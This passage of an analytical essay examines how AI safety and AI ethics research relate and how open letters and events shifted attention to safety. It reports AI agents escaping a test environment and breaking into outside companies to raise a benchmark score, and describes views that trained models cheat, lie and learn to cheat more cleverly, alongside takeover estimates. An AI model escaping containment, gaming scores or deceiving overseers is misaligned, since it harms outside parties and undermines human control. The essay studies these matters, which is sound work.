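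They then examined co-authorship among researchers with more than one paper and found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within safety or within ethics. Their other figures imply that about 47% of collaborations joined two safety researchers, 36% joined two ethics researchers and 17% crossed between the fields. If researchers had chosen co-authors without regard to field, only about 51% of collaborations would have stayed within one. The separation is therefore real, but a comparison with another pair of specialties, such as computer vision and language processing, would be needed to show whether it is unusual.

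The 83.1% figure may also exaggerate the divide between the two fields. Roytburg and Miller class about half of the researchers with two or more papers as mixed, because they had used terms from both fields. The published percentages are consistent only if the study left mixed researchers out of the calculation or assigned each of them to one side. Some mixed researchers may have done little more than use a stray keyword, but the group must include most of the people who really work in both fields.

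Roytburg and Miller also describe the links between the fields as fragile. The best-connected 1% of researchers lie on 58.0% of the shortest chains of co-authors that connect safety with ethics. But when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 52.9%, so most of the concentration comes from a few researchers having many co-authors, whatever their field. Better evidence of distance between the fields is that only 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs were within five steps of each other, compared with 21.5% when the labels were random.

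None of this shows that safety research has crowded out ethics research. Two groups can ignore each other while both grow, and the combined number of papers in this study rose from 510 in 2020 to 1,871 in 2024. Separation might even protect ethics research, since a new grant for safety takes nothing from ethics if the two groups use different funders and conferences. The two fields together made up only about 6% of the papers Roytburg and Miller collected, so most new safety researchers could have come from outside both fields.

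Testing for crowding out would require following funders, departments or individual researchers over time. It would be good evidence of crowding out if a foundation began to fund safety in 2023 and cut its ethics grants by the same amount, while similar foundations that did not fund safety kept their ethics grants steady. Researchers could also check whether people who take up safety used to work on fairness or on something unrelated, such as image recognition.

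The available evidence consists of suggestive cases. Lazar and Nelson noted in *AI safety on whose terms?* (2023) that major companies were reportedly investing heavily in AI safety while cutting the "trust and safety" teams that dealt with harms from current systems. This would be crowding out if the companies had moved money from those teams to AI safety, but they may have made the cuts simply to save money, and the timing alone doesn't show which happened. AlgorithmWatch complains that views centred on AGI and the far future receive "outsized resources", and a researcher interviewed for *Studying People to Study AI* said of a conference meant for both safety and ethics research that "the safety groups have money and presence". But safety funding crowds out ethics research only if some of the money would otherwise have gone to ethics, and donors who give because they fear extinction might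 not have funded work on biased software at all.

Researchers' own worries don't seem to have shifted much towards extinction either. In the UCL survey, taken a year after the public statement on extinction, their top concerns were all present harms.

### Can each concern help the other?

Lazar and Nelson argue that the technical approach to safety is inadequate for both current and future dangers. They don't ask people to ignore advanced AI, but they think researchers need a "sociotechnical" approach, which studies an AI system together with the people and institutions around it. For a model that advises doctors, for example, a researcher would examine how hospitals use the advice as well as how often it is right. The UK government had just put £100 million into a taskforce on advanced models, so Lazar and Nelson had a practical reason to dispute the agenda before others settled it.

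Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's *AI Safety for Everyone* is more concerned with the effects of tying safety to extinction. Researchers who want to make AI safe for other reasons may feel excluded. The public may conclude that safety is only about distant scenarios, and people who doubt those scenarios may then oppose safety measures in general. These effects would harm safety research itself, so even an advocate who cares only about extinction should take them seriously.

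Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh reviewed 383 papers to show how much of the field has motives other than preventing catastrophe. The largest group of papers dealt with noisy data and unusual inputs, and the smallest with undesirable behaviour, such as an agent that changes its own code. But they searched for words beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", so they were bound to find many papers on robustness. The search also ended in November 2023 and left out forums and most preprints, where people worried about extinction often publish. The review shows that a large body of ordinary safety engineering exists, but not how much influence each part of the field has.

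Some advocates go further and hold that the two concerns usually support each other. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, says people should generally assume that claims of distraction are false. It also treats Hoes and Gilardi's experiments as having disproved this one, which goes beyond the evidence because the experiments didn't involve legislators, funders or researchers.

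There are better reasons to expect work on catastrophic risk and work on present harms to support each other to some extent. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* says that many principles for preventing extinction have counterparts in present-day safety and ethics, which could lead to joint work. Interpretability is a good candidate, since an auditor looking for racial bias and a researcher looking for hidden aims both want to know why a model gave an answer. Campaigners may also need to talk about present harms to win support. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) proposes mobilising the public against AI risk through nearer concerns, including jobs, relationships and mental health.

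Work on catastrophic risk competes with other work for grants, professorships and researchers' time. But some measures can help both, such as laws that require companies to report accidents and tools for examining models.

### How many researchers should work on one problem?

In "The Division of Cognitive Labor" (1990), the philosopher Philip Kitcher argued that a scientific community can do better by spreading its members over several approaches than by sending everyone to the most promising one. The first few people on a neglected approach may achieve a lot, while one more person on a crowded approach adds little.

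A simple model shows how this works. Suppose that *n* researchers solve a problem with probability

*p* = 1 − exp(−0.005*n*)

The first 100 researchers raise the chance of success from zero to 39%. If 600 people are already working on the problem, another 100 raise it by only two percentage points. Now suppose 1,000 researchers face two such problems, and solving the larger one is worth 4 while solving the smaller one is worth 1. The expected value of their work is

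4 × (1 − exp(−0.005*n*)) + 1 − exp(−0.005 × (1000 − *n*))

where *n* is the number working on the larger problem. This is highest when moving one more person would gain as much on one problem as it loses on the other, which means that

4 × exp(−0.005*n*) = exp(−0.005 × (1000 − *n*))

Taking logarithms gives *n* = 500 + 100 × ln 4, or about 639.

| Researchers on the larger problem | On the smaller problem | Chance of solving the larger | Chance of solving the smaller | Expected value |
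|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 | 99% | 0% | 3.97 |
| 800 | 200 | 98% | 63% | 4.56 |
| 639 | 361 | 96% | 84% | 4.67 |
| 500 | 500 | 92% | 92% | 4.59 |

Sending everyone to the larger problem is the worst of these choices, even though that problem is four times as important. Dividing people in proportion to importance, 800 to 200, is slightly worse than dividing them equally. Someone can therefore think catastrophe matters much more than present harm and still want many researchers to work on present harm.

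But the result depends on how much more the larger problem matters. If it is worth *v* times the smaller one, the best number of people to assign to it is 500 + 100 × ln *v*, up to all 1,000. Once *v* passes about 148, everyone should work on the larger problem. Some people think preventing extinction is thousands of times more valuable than preventing any present harm, even after allowing for how unlikely extinction may be. With a *v* that high, the model assigns no one to present harms. The model can't settle disagreements about *v*, and many of the disputes between safety and ethics researchers are ultimately about *v*.

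The answer also depends on how hard each problem is. If each researcher makes only a tenth as much progress on the larger problem, the best number working on it rises from 639 to about 742, because the easier problem needs fewer people. If each makes only a hundredth as much progress, the best number falls to about 353, because extra effort on the larger problem is mostly wasted. When Ng complained that he didn't know how to work productively on distant dangers, he was in effect claiming that progress would be very slow. Nobody has a reliable estimate of the true rate.

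The model leaves out a good deal else:

- It treats researchers as interchangeable, although an expert on discrimination law might achieve little in interpretability.
- It assumes that solving one problem doesn't help with the other. If tools for finding hidden aims also find bias, the exact division matters less.
- It fixes the total at 1,000, but a popular subject can bring new people into the field or draw them from a third subject.
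- It ignores time. If a catastrophe might happen soon, there is a case for working on it first and returning to slower problems later.

Researchers choose their own problems, partly for money and reputation. Kitcher thought that these motives could help spread researchers across different approaches, because an ambitious scientist has a better chance of getting credit on a less crowded one. That works less well if funders and employers reward people for choosing a crowded one.

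### When a dominant agenda narrows its methods

Kitcher's reasoning also applies inside safety research. If most of the people who hire, fund and review have the same training, they may prefer the methods they know, and newcomers will learn those methods to get a job. Ahmed and colleagues imagined a student who relies on a single community. Such a student would be unlikely to notice what that community leaves out.

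*Studying People to Study AI* found signs of such a preference in a survey of 93 safety and ethics researchers and interviews with 17 of them. In every discipline it compared, researchers thought studies of real people would be useful more often than they did them. Technical researchers valued these studies less than sociotechnical researchers did, and collaborated least with other disciplines. One technical researcher in industry complained of an "obsession with a single metric", a score from 0 to 100 that someone made up and people adopt as the measure of goodness.

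Money and career concerns reinforce the preference for computational work over research on people. One interviewee said a computational paper costs under $1,000, while another had to abandon a planned $300,000 study of people working with AI after losing a grant. Some interviewees had supervisors who opposed research on people. A woman in a theoretical group avoided it because she feared colleagues would dismiss it as "'woman' research".

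Technical researchers also have sound reasons for caution. Interviewees from several disciplines said existing experiments on people were badly designed, and companies update their models so often that a slow study may describe a system nobody uses any more. The sample is also limited, because the team recruited mainly through one conference and people who agreed to an interview were probably more interested in human research than most. The divide may also be less sharp than it sounds, since 77 of the 93 said they worked in more than one area.

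Research on explainable AI shows the risk of using too narrow a set of methods. Researchers built tools to explain a model's decisions, assuming that explanations would help people use AI well. When others tested this on people, they found that explanations could make users rely too much on the model and make worse decisions. A safety researcher who tests an oversight method only on simulated overseers could make the same mistake, with more at stake.

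People from both fields have tried to widen the agenda. Stanford HAI's *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety* (2024) describes a November 2023 meeting between safety researchers and people who study fairness and accountability. *Research Agenda for Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Safety* (Curtis, Iyer and colleagues, 2025) acknowledges past conflict between the groups but finds that they want many of the same outcomes. Krueger, who has warned about extinction for years, is a co-author, as is Kirk-Giannini, who argued for the wide definition of safety.

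*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* would change the standard of evidence. It points out that a 99.9% success rate is excellent in most AI research, but that safety researchers should care most about the other 0.1%. It proposes a code that journals, funders and laboratories could use to score papers on eight principles, including independent verification. In its pilot, only four of ten alignment papers reported worst-case or adversarial results. Such a code could make existing research more reliable, but it wouldn't change which questions researchers study.

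Roytburg and Miller want researchers to combine methods, for instance by using interpretability tools in audits for bias, and by asking the people a system affects to help define the values it should follow. They also want shared benchmarks. One might test whether a model treats different groups of people fairly while resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get round its safeguards. That would reveal trade-offs that separate tests miss, but it could also give researchers one more score to optimise.

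Their third proposal, joint conference tracks with mixed review panels, seems the most promising of the three because it changes who decides what good evidence is, but it is easy to do badly. An interviewee who had attended a conference meant to bring the fields together said that the bridging "didn't quite work this year". *Studying People to Study AI* warns of "human-washing", in which researchers add human participants to make a study look valid. A panel of mostly technical researchers could ask every author for a small user study but still judge papers by their benchmark scores.

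## Have public warnings and events changed the field's attention?

Politicians and voters pay more attention to AI safety than they did before the public warnings and AI incidents of recent years. The effect on researchers is harder to establish. Safety's share of conference papers grew fastest in the year after ChatGPT came out and hundreds of experts warned of extinction from AI, but ChatGPT probably contributed more to that growth than the warnings did. It is too early to tell from the main conferences whether researchers have responded to the events of summer 2026, when AI agents attacked outside companies.

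### Open letters since 2023

| Statement | Date | Who signed | What they wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter | March 2023 | Researchers including Bengio and Russell, and Elon Musk | A pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4 |
| Extinction statement | May 2023 | The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and hundreds of experts | Global priority for the risk of extinction |
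| Letter on the right to warn | June 2024 | 13 current and former company employees | Freedom for staff to criticise their companies over risks |
| Statement on superintelligence | October 2025 | Researchers and other public figures | A ban on developing superintelligence until two conditions are met |
| Pacing the Frontier | July 2026 | More than 1,100 company employees at launch | Tools for slowing automated AI development |

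The Future of Life Institute published the pause letter about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4. Signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium if laboratories refused to pause. Musk was the only leader of an AI company to sign, according to *What open letters have been written about AI safety?*, and no leading laboratory paused.

Two months later the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that began "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and compared the danger with pandemics and nuclear war. TIME reported that Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei, who ran the three leading companies, all signed it. The statement contained no request to anyone in particular, so they could sign without changing anything at their companies.

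FLI's 2025 statement was much more demanding. Signatories called for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there was both broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely and strong public support. The first condition would give AI researchers' opinions legal weight, but surveys of those opinions have low response rates, and their results vary with slight changes to the questions. A government that adopted the ban would need a better way to tell when researchers agreed.

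The letter Pacing the Frontier asked for less but had more support inside the companies. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) counted 1,134 signatories on launch day, 28 July, all employed by companies building frontier models. Amodei, Ilya Sutskever and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, all signed. The total had reached 1,324 when Willison (2026) wrote about the letter in early August.

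In a letter, employees of frontier US AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", according to MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026). Automated AI development means AI systems doing the research that produces better AI systems. The signatories argued that competition discourages every company and country from slowing down alone, and that nobody has the tools to slow down together. But they didn't ask anyone to slow down yet, and The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that they disagreed with one another. The letter therefore shows that many insiders want the option of slowing down, but it gives much less evidence of how many would use it.

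Still, far more employees were willing to speak up than two years earlier. Six of the 13 people who signed the 2024 letter stayed anonymous, according to The Hill. The signatories complained that confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns with anyone except the companies that might be at fault. On the 2026 letter's launch day, 267 of its 1,134 signatories, almost a quarter, were anonymous, according to a copy of the list in *Pacing the Frontier* by the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026). But the 2026 letter was less risky to sign. The 2024 letter criticized employers, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the 2026 letter, according to thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

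### Why Hinton and Bengio changed their minds

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, left Google in May 2023 so that he could speak freely about the dangers of AI. He had thought machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away, but he no longer believed that. In interviews that month he gave two main reasons for changing his mind. First, language models knew far more than any one person despite having far fewer connections than a human brain, so their way of learning might be better. Second, thousands of copies of a model can each learn something different and share it almost instantly, which people can't do.

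Yoshua Bengio also changed his mind because of what the new systems could do. In 2016 he had said that some people grossly overestimated AI's progress. In 2023 he cut his estimate of the time until human-level AI from decades or centuries to between 5 and 20 years. By 2026 he was campaigning for a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with little human help. *What I saw around the Curve, 2026* (Pariser, 2026) describes him pressing speakers about it throughout a conference in Berkeley.

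ChatGPT and GPT-4 prompted some of the most influential warnings. If Bengio's signature on the pause letter then persuaded other researchers, both the letter and the technology contributed to the change in attention.

Their change of view also weakened an old objection. Critics had dismissed Bostrom as a philosopher and Russell as a researcher from the era before deep learning, but they couldn't say either about two founders of deep learning. Hinton has kept up his advocacy since leaving Google. In January 2026 the University of Toronto announced a $700,000 gift to support that advocacy (*What happens when AI is smarter than us?*, 2026). The gift came from Good Ventures, a foundation that also provides much of Coefficient Giving's money. Hinton began speaking out three years before the gift, so the money can't explain why he changed his mind.

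### The attack on Hugging Face

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a closed test environment and broken into at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. The agents were trying to raise their score on a cybersecurity test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Altman said it was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and that it had forced OpenAI to pause training its models. He later said that AI companies might have to limit the rate of progress to give society time to prepare.

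The attack resembled reward hacking, one of the problems Amodei and colleagues described in 2016, because the agents looked for a better score outside the test. Many machine learning researchers also had a personal reason to care about the attack, because they use Hugging Face to share models and data.

People disagree about how much the attack reveals. Paul Christiano, who helped invent the training method behind ChatGPT and joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in September, thinks it followed nearly the same path as an AI takeover attempt would. The main differences, in his view, were that the agents didn't treat people as obstacles to overcome and had no ambition to take full control. But those differences are large, and someone less worried could say that a company trained agents to break into computers and then didn't contain them properly. Better security would then solve most of the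 problem, whereas on Christiano's view it would mainly buy time.

An unnamed laboratory leader told the Berkeley conference that the attack had made him substantially more concerned about losing control of AI. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, warning that AI could kill everyone. According to thezvi, his resignation drew more attention than the attack alone had. Robert O'Callahan then left Google over the speed of AI progress.

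Christiano was among those who supported Coxon's warning. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) reports that he had long expected AI to develop fairly gradually and turn out safe, but now saw a meaningful risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term".

The attack probably wasn't the only reason so many employees signed Pacing the Frontier a week later. Organisers published it with more than 1,100 signatures, which would be a lot to collect in seven days, and its argument was about automated research, not escaped agents. The attack may have encouraged people to sign a letter that was already being prepared.

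### Two theories of how attention rises and falls

Political scientists call an event like the attack a focusing event. Thomas Birkland's *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (1998) defines these as sudden, fairly rare events that cause harm or reveal that greater harm is possible. The harm falls on a particular place or group, and policymakers and the public learn about the event at about the same time. His examples include earthquakes, oil spills and nuclear accidents.

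Birkland argued that an event has more effect if organised groups are ready to use it. Environmental groups used the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of 1989 to help break a long deadlock in Congress over oil-spill law. Hurricanes had less effect because few groups were campaigning on hurricane policy. The Hugging Face attack fits his definition well. Safety advocates had spent a decade building organisations and writing proposals, so his theory predicts that politicians would respond quickly. The release of ChatGPT fits less obviously because it wasn't a disaster, but it did reveal to people like Hinton that greater harm was possible.

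Anthony Downs was more pessimistic about how long attention lasts. In *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972) he described an "issue-attention cycle" with five stages:

- Experts know about a problem, but the public takes little notice.
- An event alarms the public, and people are optimistic that society can solve the problem.
- They learn how much a solution would cost and who would have to give something up.
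- Many become discouraged or bored, and interest falls.
- Another problem takes its place, though the organisations and policies created in the meantime often survive.

Downs thought this happens to problems that don't hurt most people directly, that come from arrangements that benefit a majority or a powerful minority, and that aren't exciting enough to stay in the news. AI risk fits the first two conditions, since most people have never suffered from an escaped agent and many profit from AI. It fits the third poorly, because companies keep releasing new models, some of which cause new incidents.

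Safety's share of papers rose to 6.1% in 2025 and 8.3% in 2026. If Downs's cycle applied to researchers, the share should have peaked a year or two after 2023 and then declined. A decline could still come, but researchers' interest has already lasted longer than brief alarm about the 2023 letters would explain. Downs was writing about the public, who can quickly stop thinking about a problem, whereas a professor who has hired students, won a grant and learned new methods has reasons to continue after news coverage fades.

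### Did ChatGPT or the letters increase safety research?

Safety's share of papers at the three main conferences rose from 1.5% in 2023 to 4.2% in 2024. *Whose Safety?* found almost the same rise, from 1.5% to 4.0%, at ten conferences. The results are only partly independent, because the ten include the three main conferences and both studies used DeepSeek models to sort papers into similar categories. But *Whose Safety?* also tried another company's model on a sample, and the two models' decisions about which papers to keep as candidates for safety or ethics matched 98% of the time.

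The yearly growth rates show how unusual 2024 was.

| Change | Safety's share was multiplied by |
|---|---|
| 2021 to 2022 | 1.4 |
| 2022 to 2023 | 1.6 |
| 2023 to 2024 | 2.7 |
| 2024 to 2025 | 1.5 |
| 2025 to 2026 | 1.4 |

In the other four years, the share of safety papers grew by a factor of about 1.5. At that rate, it would have reached 2.3% in 2024, or about 204 papers. The conferences accepted 370, roughly double the expected number, but the faster growth didn't continue. Some of the extra 166 papers may be classification errors.

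ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022 and both letters followed within six months, so the yearly figures can't separate their effects. Submission deadlines help a little, because a paper submitted before an event can't be a response to it. ICLR normally takes papers in September for the following year's meeting, ICML around the end of January and NeurIPS in May.

| Conference | Papers due | The latest events authors could have known about |
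|---|---|---|
| ICLR 2023 | September 2022 | None of them |
| ICML 2023 | January 2023 | ChatGPT, for two months |
| NeurIPS 2023 | May 2023 | ChatGPT for over five months, the pause letter for two |
| ICLR 2024 | September 2023 | ChatGPT and both letters |
| ICML 2026 | January 2026 | The October 2025 statement |
| NeurIPS 2026 | May 2026 | The October 2025 statement |
| ICLR 2027 | September 2026 | The Hugging Face attack, for two months |

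NeurIPS 2023 is the most informative case because its authors had known about ChatGPT for months but hadn't seen the extinction statement. It accepted 3,218 of the 6,619 papers at the three main conferences that year. Even if all 101 of the year's safety papers had been at NeurIPS, they would have made up only 3.1% of its papers. The real share was probably much closer to 1.5%, since *How much of ML research is about AI safety* found similar shares at all three conferences.

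Most of the rise came from papers submitted after May 2023. This is weak evidence that the letters caused it, because many researchers can't change direction in five months. They have to finish existing projects, learn new methods and run experiments. The delay is what one would expect if ChatGPT had caused the rise and researchers needed a year to respond.

Researchers' choice of topics is better evidence, and it suggests that ChatGPT changed the field's attention more than the extinction statement did. The people who signed the statement were worried about catastrophe, so if they had persuaded many researchers to change subject, there should now be many papers on systems that deceive their overseers, on controlling such systems and on dangerous capabilities. *Whose Safety?* found only 28 papers on scheming, control, dangerous-capability tests and biological risk among 2,182 safety papers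 from 2020 to 2025. Most of the growth was in research on attacking, training and restricting language models. That research became easier and more useful once millions of people were using chatbots.

An open letter about extinction is also unlikely to explain the growth in research on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to give answers that people prefer. Researchers ask people to compare pairs of answers, use the comparisons to train a second model that predicts which answers people will like, and then train the original model to score well with the second one. Safety researchers, including Christiano, developed the method, and OpenAI used it to turn a language model into ChatGPT. Many engineers have since adopted it to make chatbots more helpful. *A genealogy of AI safety*, an essay on how the field's research directions arose, gives a rough count of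 25 preprints on RLHF in 2021 and 1,777 in 2025. It attributes the growth to RLHF having become standard practice in machine learning.

Surveys also give little sign that the letters changed researchers' opinions of safety. About 70% of AI Impacts' respondents wanted safety to get more priority both in 2022, before ChatGPT, and in late 2023, after both letters. But their forecast for when machines would outperform people at every task became more than a decade earlier. The new systems seem to have impressed researchers more than the warnings did.

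If researchers had simply followed the new technology, ethics research should have grown too, because chatbots also raise questions about bias, privacy and misinformation. *Whose Safety?* found that ethics papers stayed between 5% and 7% of the total from 2020 to 2025, and safety overtook them in 2025 by 1,282 papers to 1,213. The letters, or donors' funding for safety, could explain why only safety gained. But the study's classification rules also favoured safety. A paper on social bias in a language model counted as safety if the researchers tested the model mainly through red-teaming or guardrails. As researchers adopted those methods, some work that might once have counted as ethics would have counted as safety instead.

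The letters could also have helped safety research without changing anyone's research topic. A reviewer who knew that Hinton was worried might have been less inclined to reject a paper on loss of control, and a student might have found it easier to persuade a supervisor to approve a safety project. Interviews with researchers who published their first safety paper in 2024 could test this, especially if interviewers asked when each project began and what prompted it. Nobody seems to have done such interviews yet.

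### Researchers since the attack

The 8.3% figure for 2026 covers ICLR and ICML, whose papers were all due months before the Hugging Face attack. NeurIPS papers were also due months before it, so although the conference runs from 6 to 13 December 2026, its final list of papers will mainly reflect what interested researchers in the spring.

The rest of the NeurIPS programme doesn't suggest that safety has become the central subject. NeurIPS (2026) described the themes of its 13 invited talks as foundational machine learning, AI for science and mathematics, and AI's ethical, social and environmental effects. A speaker could discuss loss of control under several of these themes, but the organisers didn't mention it.

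NeurIPS also accepted 102 workshops from 477 proposals. Of the 48 in Sydney, listed by NeurIPS (2026), only one has "safety" in its title. About five others deal with closely related subjects, such as interpretability or checking that agents are reliable. Four have titles that mention world models or world modelling, in which a system learns to predict how its surroundings will change. One workshop is on autonomous machine learning research, which the signatories of Pacing the Frontier want to be able to slow down. NeurIPS announced the list on 10 August, less than three weeks after OpenAI's disclosure, so organisers almost certainly wrote their proposals before they knew about the attack.

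Workshop papers are more recent. NeurIPS suggested a deadline of 29 August for them, more than five weeks after the disclosure, which was enough time to write a short paper about it. The September deadline for ICLR 2027 was the first for full papers after the attack. ICLR publishes rejected papers as well as accepted ones, so researchers will be able to count every submission.

A higher safety share at ICLR 2027 wouldn't by itself show that the attack mattered. If the share at the main conferences keeps growing by a factor of 1.4 or 1.5 a year, it will reach about 12% in 2027 anyway. ICLR has also limited how many papers each author can submit, with a stricter limit for newcomers, which could change safety's share in either direction. The topics of the safety papers should be more informative than their total share. Since 2019 the main conferences have accepted only nine papers on control,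 53 on monitoring and 45 on the safety of systems with several agents. A sudden increase in these subjects would be hard to explain by existing trends. Such an increase may not appear until ICML 2027, because two months is very little time for a serious experiment.

Until then, most of the evidence is about opinions. The Cybernews poll of October 2026 doesn't show whether the attack changed researchers' minds, because it was too small and its questions differed too much from earlier ones. Pariser found near-panic beneath the friendly mood at the Berkeley conference, and a friend at a major laboratory told him that companies had plans for controlling AI for the next 14 months but no reasonable plan after that. The conference attracts laboratory staff, safety activists, funders and politicians who are already interested in such questions, so its mood is a poor guide to how the average NeurIPS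 author feels.

Christiano's Hinton Lectures, given in Toronto in November 2026, were the most detailed public warning after the attack. He argued that companies train models to get high scores, so the models increasingly cheat and lie, and that punishing them for cheating sometimes makes them cheat more cleverly. He also expected progress to accelerate. In October AI had produced a burst of mathematical results that he thought surpassed the previous decade's, and BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports that he asked what would happen if machine learning research sped up in the same way. He conceded that machine learning is messier than mathematics and depends more on computing power, but pointed out that companies are investing heavily in automating it.

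News reports of his views contain several probabilities that are easy to confuse.

| What Christiano estimated | Probability |
|---|---|
| AI powerful enough to overthrow a government exists within a year, if nobody slows down | 1 in 3 |
| AI takes over next year | About 10% |
| AI eventually takes over, if companies build it as fast and as easily as they can | About 50% |

The first figure, from *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), is about what AI could do, while the second, reported in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026), is about what it would do. Christiano told his audience that such numbers are subjective opinions, unsupported by any quantitative model or set of comparable past events.

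Jensen Huang, formerly chief executive of Nvidia, had made a similar point more bluntly in September, saying that Hinton's figure of 10% was "not grounded on science". Hinton puts the chance that AI escapes human control and wipes out humanity at 10% to 20%. Huang is right that nobody has measured this risk, but confident claims that it is negligible aren't based on measurement either.

The lectures did impress Hinton. Freedom Bunker's *That's Terrifying* (2026) reports that he had been telling people AI might become more intelligent than humans within ten years, and that he called it "terrifying" that Christiano thought it might take only 18 months. But Hinton was already worried and helped to found the charity that organised the lectures. If a sceptic such as Yann LeCun had changed his mind, that would be stronger evidence of a change in the field. LeCun signed the 2017 Asilomar AI principles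 while remaining sceptical of existential risk, so signing a broad statement doesn't show that someone accepts the main argument.

### Politicians and voters

Politicians responded within weeks, much as Birkland's theory would predict. On 4 August, in *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition* (2026), Gottheimer, a Democratic member of Congress, cited attacks by OpenAI and Anthropic models as proof that AI needed mandatory rules. A month later the main sponsors of state laws on frontier AI called the incidents "a warning shot to us all" in the New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026).

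Advocates noticed that lawmakers had become easier to reach. Nate Soares of MIRI told the magazine *Intelligencer* that he used to struggle to get their attention. He says that when he met one representative in Washington after Coxon's resignation, about six members of Congress came in and asked how much time was left and what they should do. An enthusiastic viewer quoted by thezvi reported that senators from both parties at a Senate hearing on rogue AI knew the details of the Hugging Face attack, and that one asked whether Congress should simply make recursive self-improvement illegal. Senators who attend a hearing on rogue AI are probably more interested in it than most.

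Birkland's point about organised groups helps explain the speed. Soares had been asking for meetings for years, and Representative Greg Casar was already worried after reading *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Soares wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Lawmakers who wanted an explanation of the attack could turn to people who already had one.

In November, European leaders held the first EU summit devoted to AI and invited two outside speakers to the opening session. Hinton was to talk about AI's effects on society and security, and Arthur Mensch, who runs the French AI company Mistral, about European competitiveness. According to Freedom Bunker, most of the leaders came to discuss how to catch up with the United States and China. This looks like Downs's third stage, in which people find out what they would have to give up, since a government that wants a larger AI industry has a reason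 not to slow it down.

Like AI researchers, American voters can say that extinction is a real possibility and still put many other issues first. The pollster David Shor found that 64% thought it at least somewhat likely that AI could threaten humanity's survival. AI's importance to voters rose as much in a single week as it had in the whole previous year, but it still ranked only 22nd of 39 issues, about level with crime.

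The midterm elections in November are hard to interpret as a vote on AI safety. In one poll, 56% of voters said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their choice for Congress, though more named government corruption, the cost of living, the Iran war or immigration enforcement. Voters in ten states also voted directly on data centres, and in 44 of the 45 completed counts they supported restrictions or rejected new projects. But the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #85* acknowledges that the campaigns against data centres were mainly about noise, electricity bills and the environment. It adds that blocking data centres in some states would mostly move them elsewhere, and that companies can improve AI without building more of them.

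Public and political attention could eventually change what researchers study. A government that required companies to prove they could control their agents would create jobs for people who can test for this. A legislature alarmed by an attack might fund safety research at universities, which would reduce the field's dependence on a few donors. But grants take time to turn into papers, and if Downs is right, the public's alarm could fade before researchers have published anything in response.
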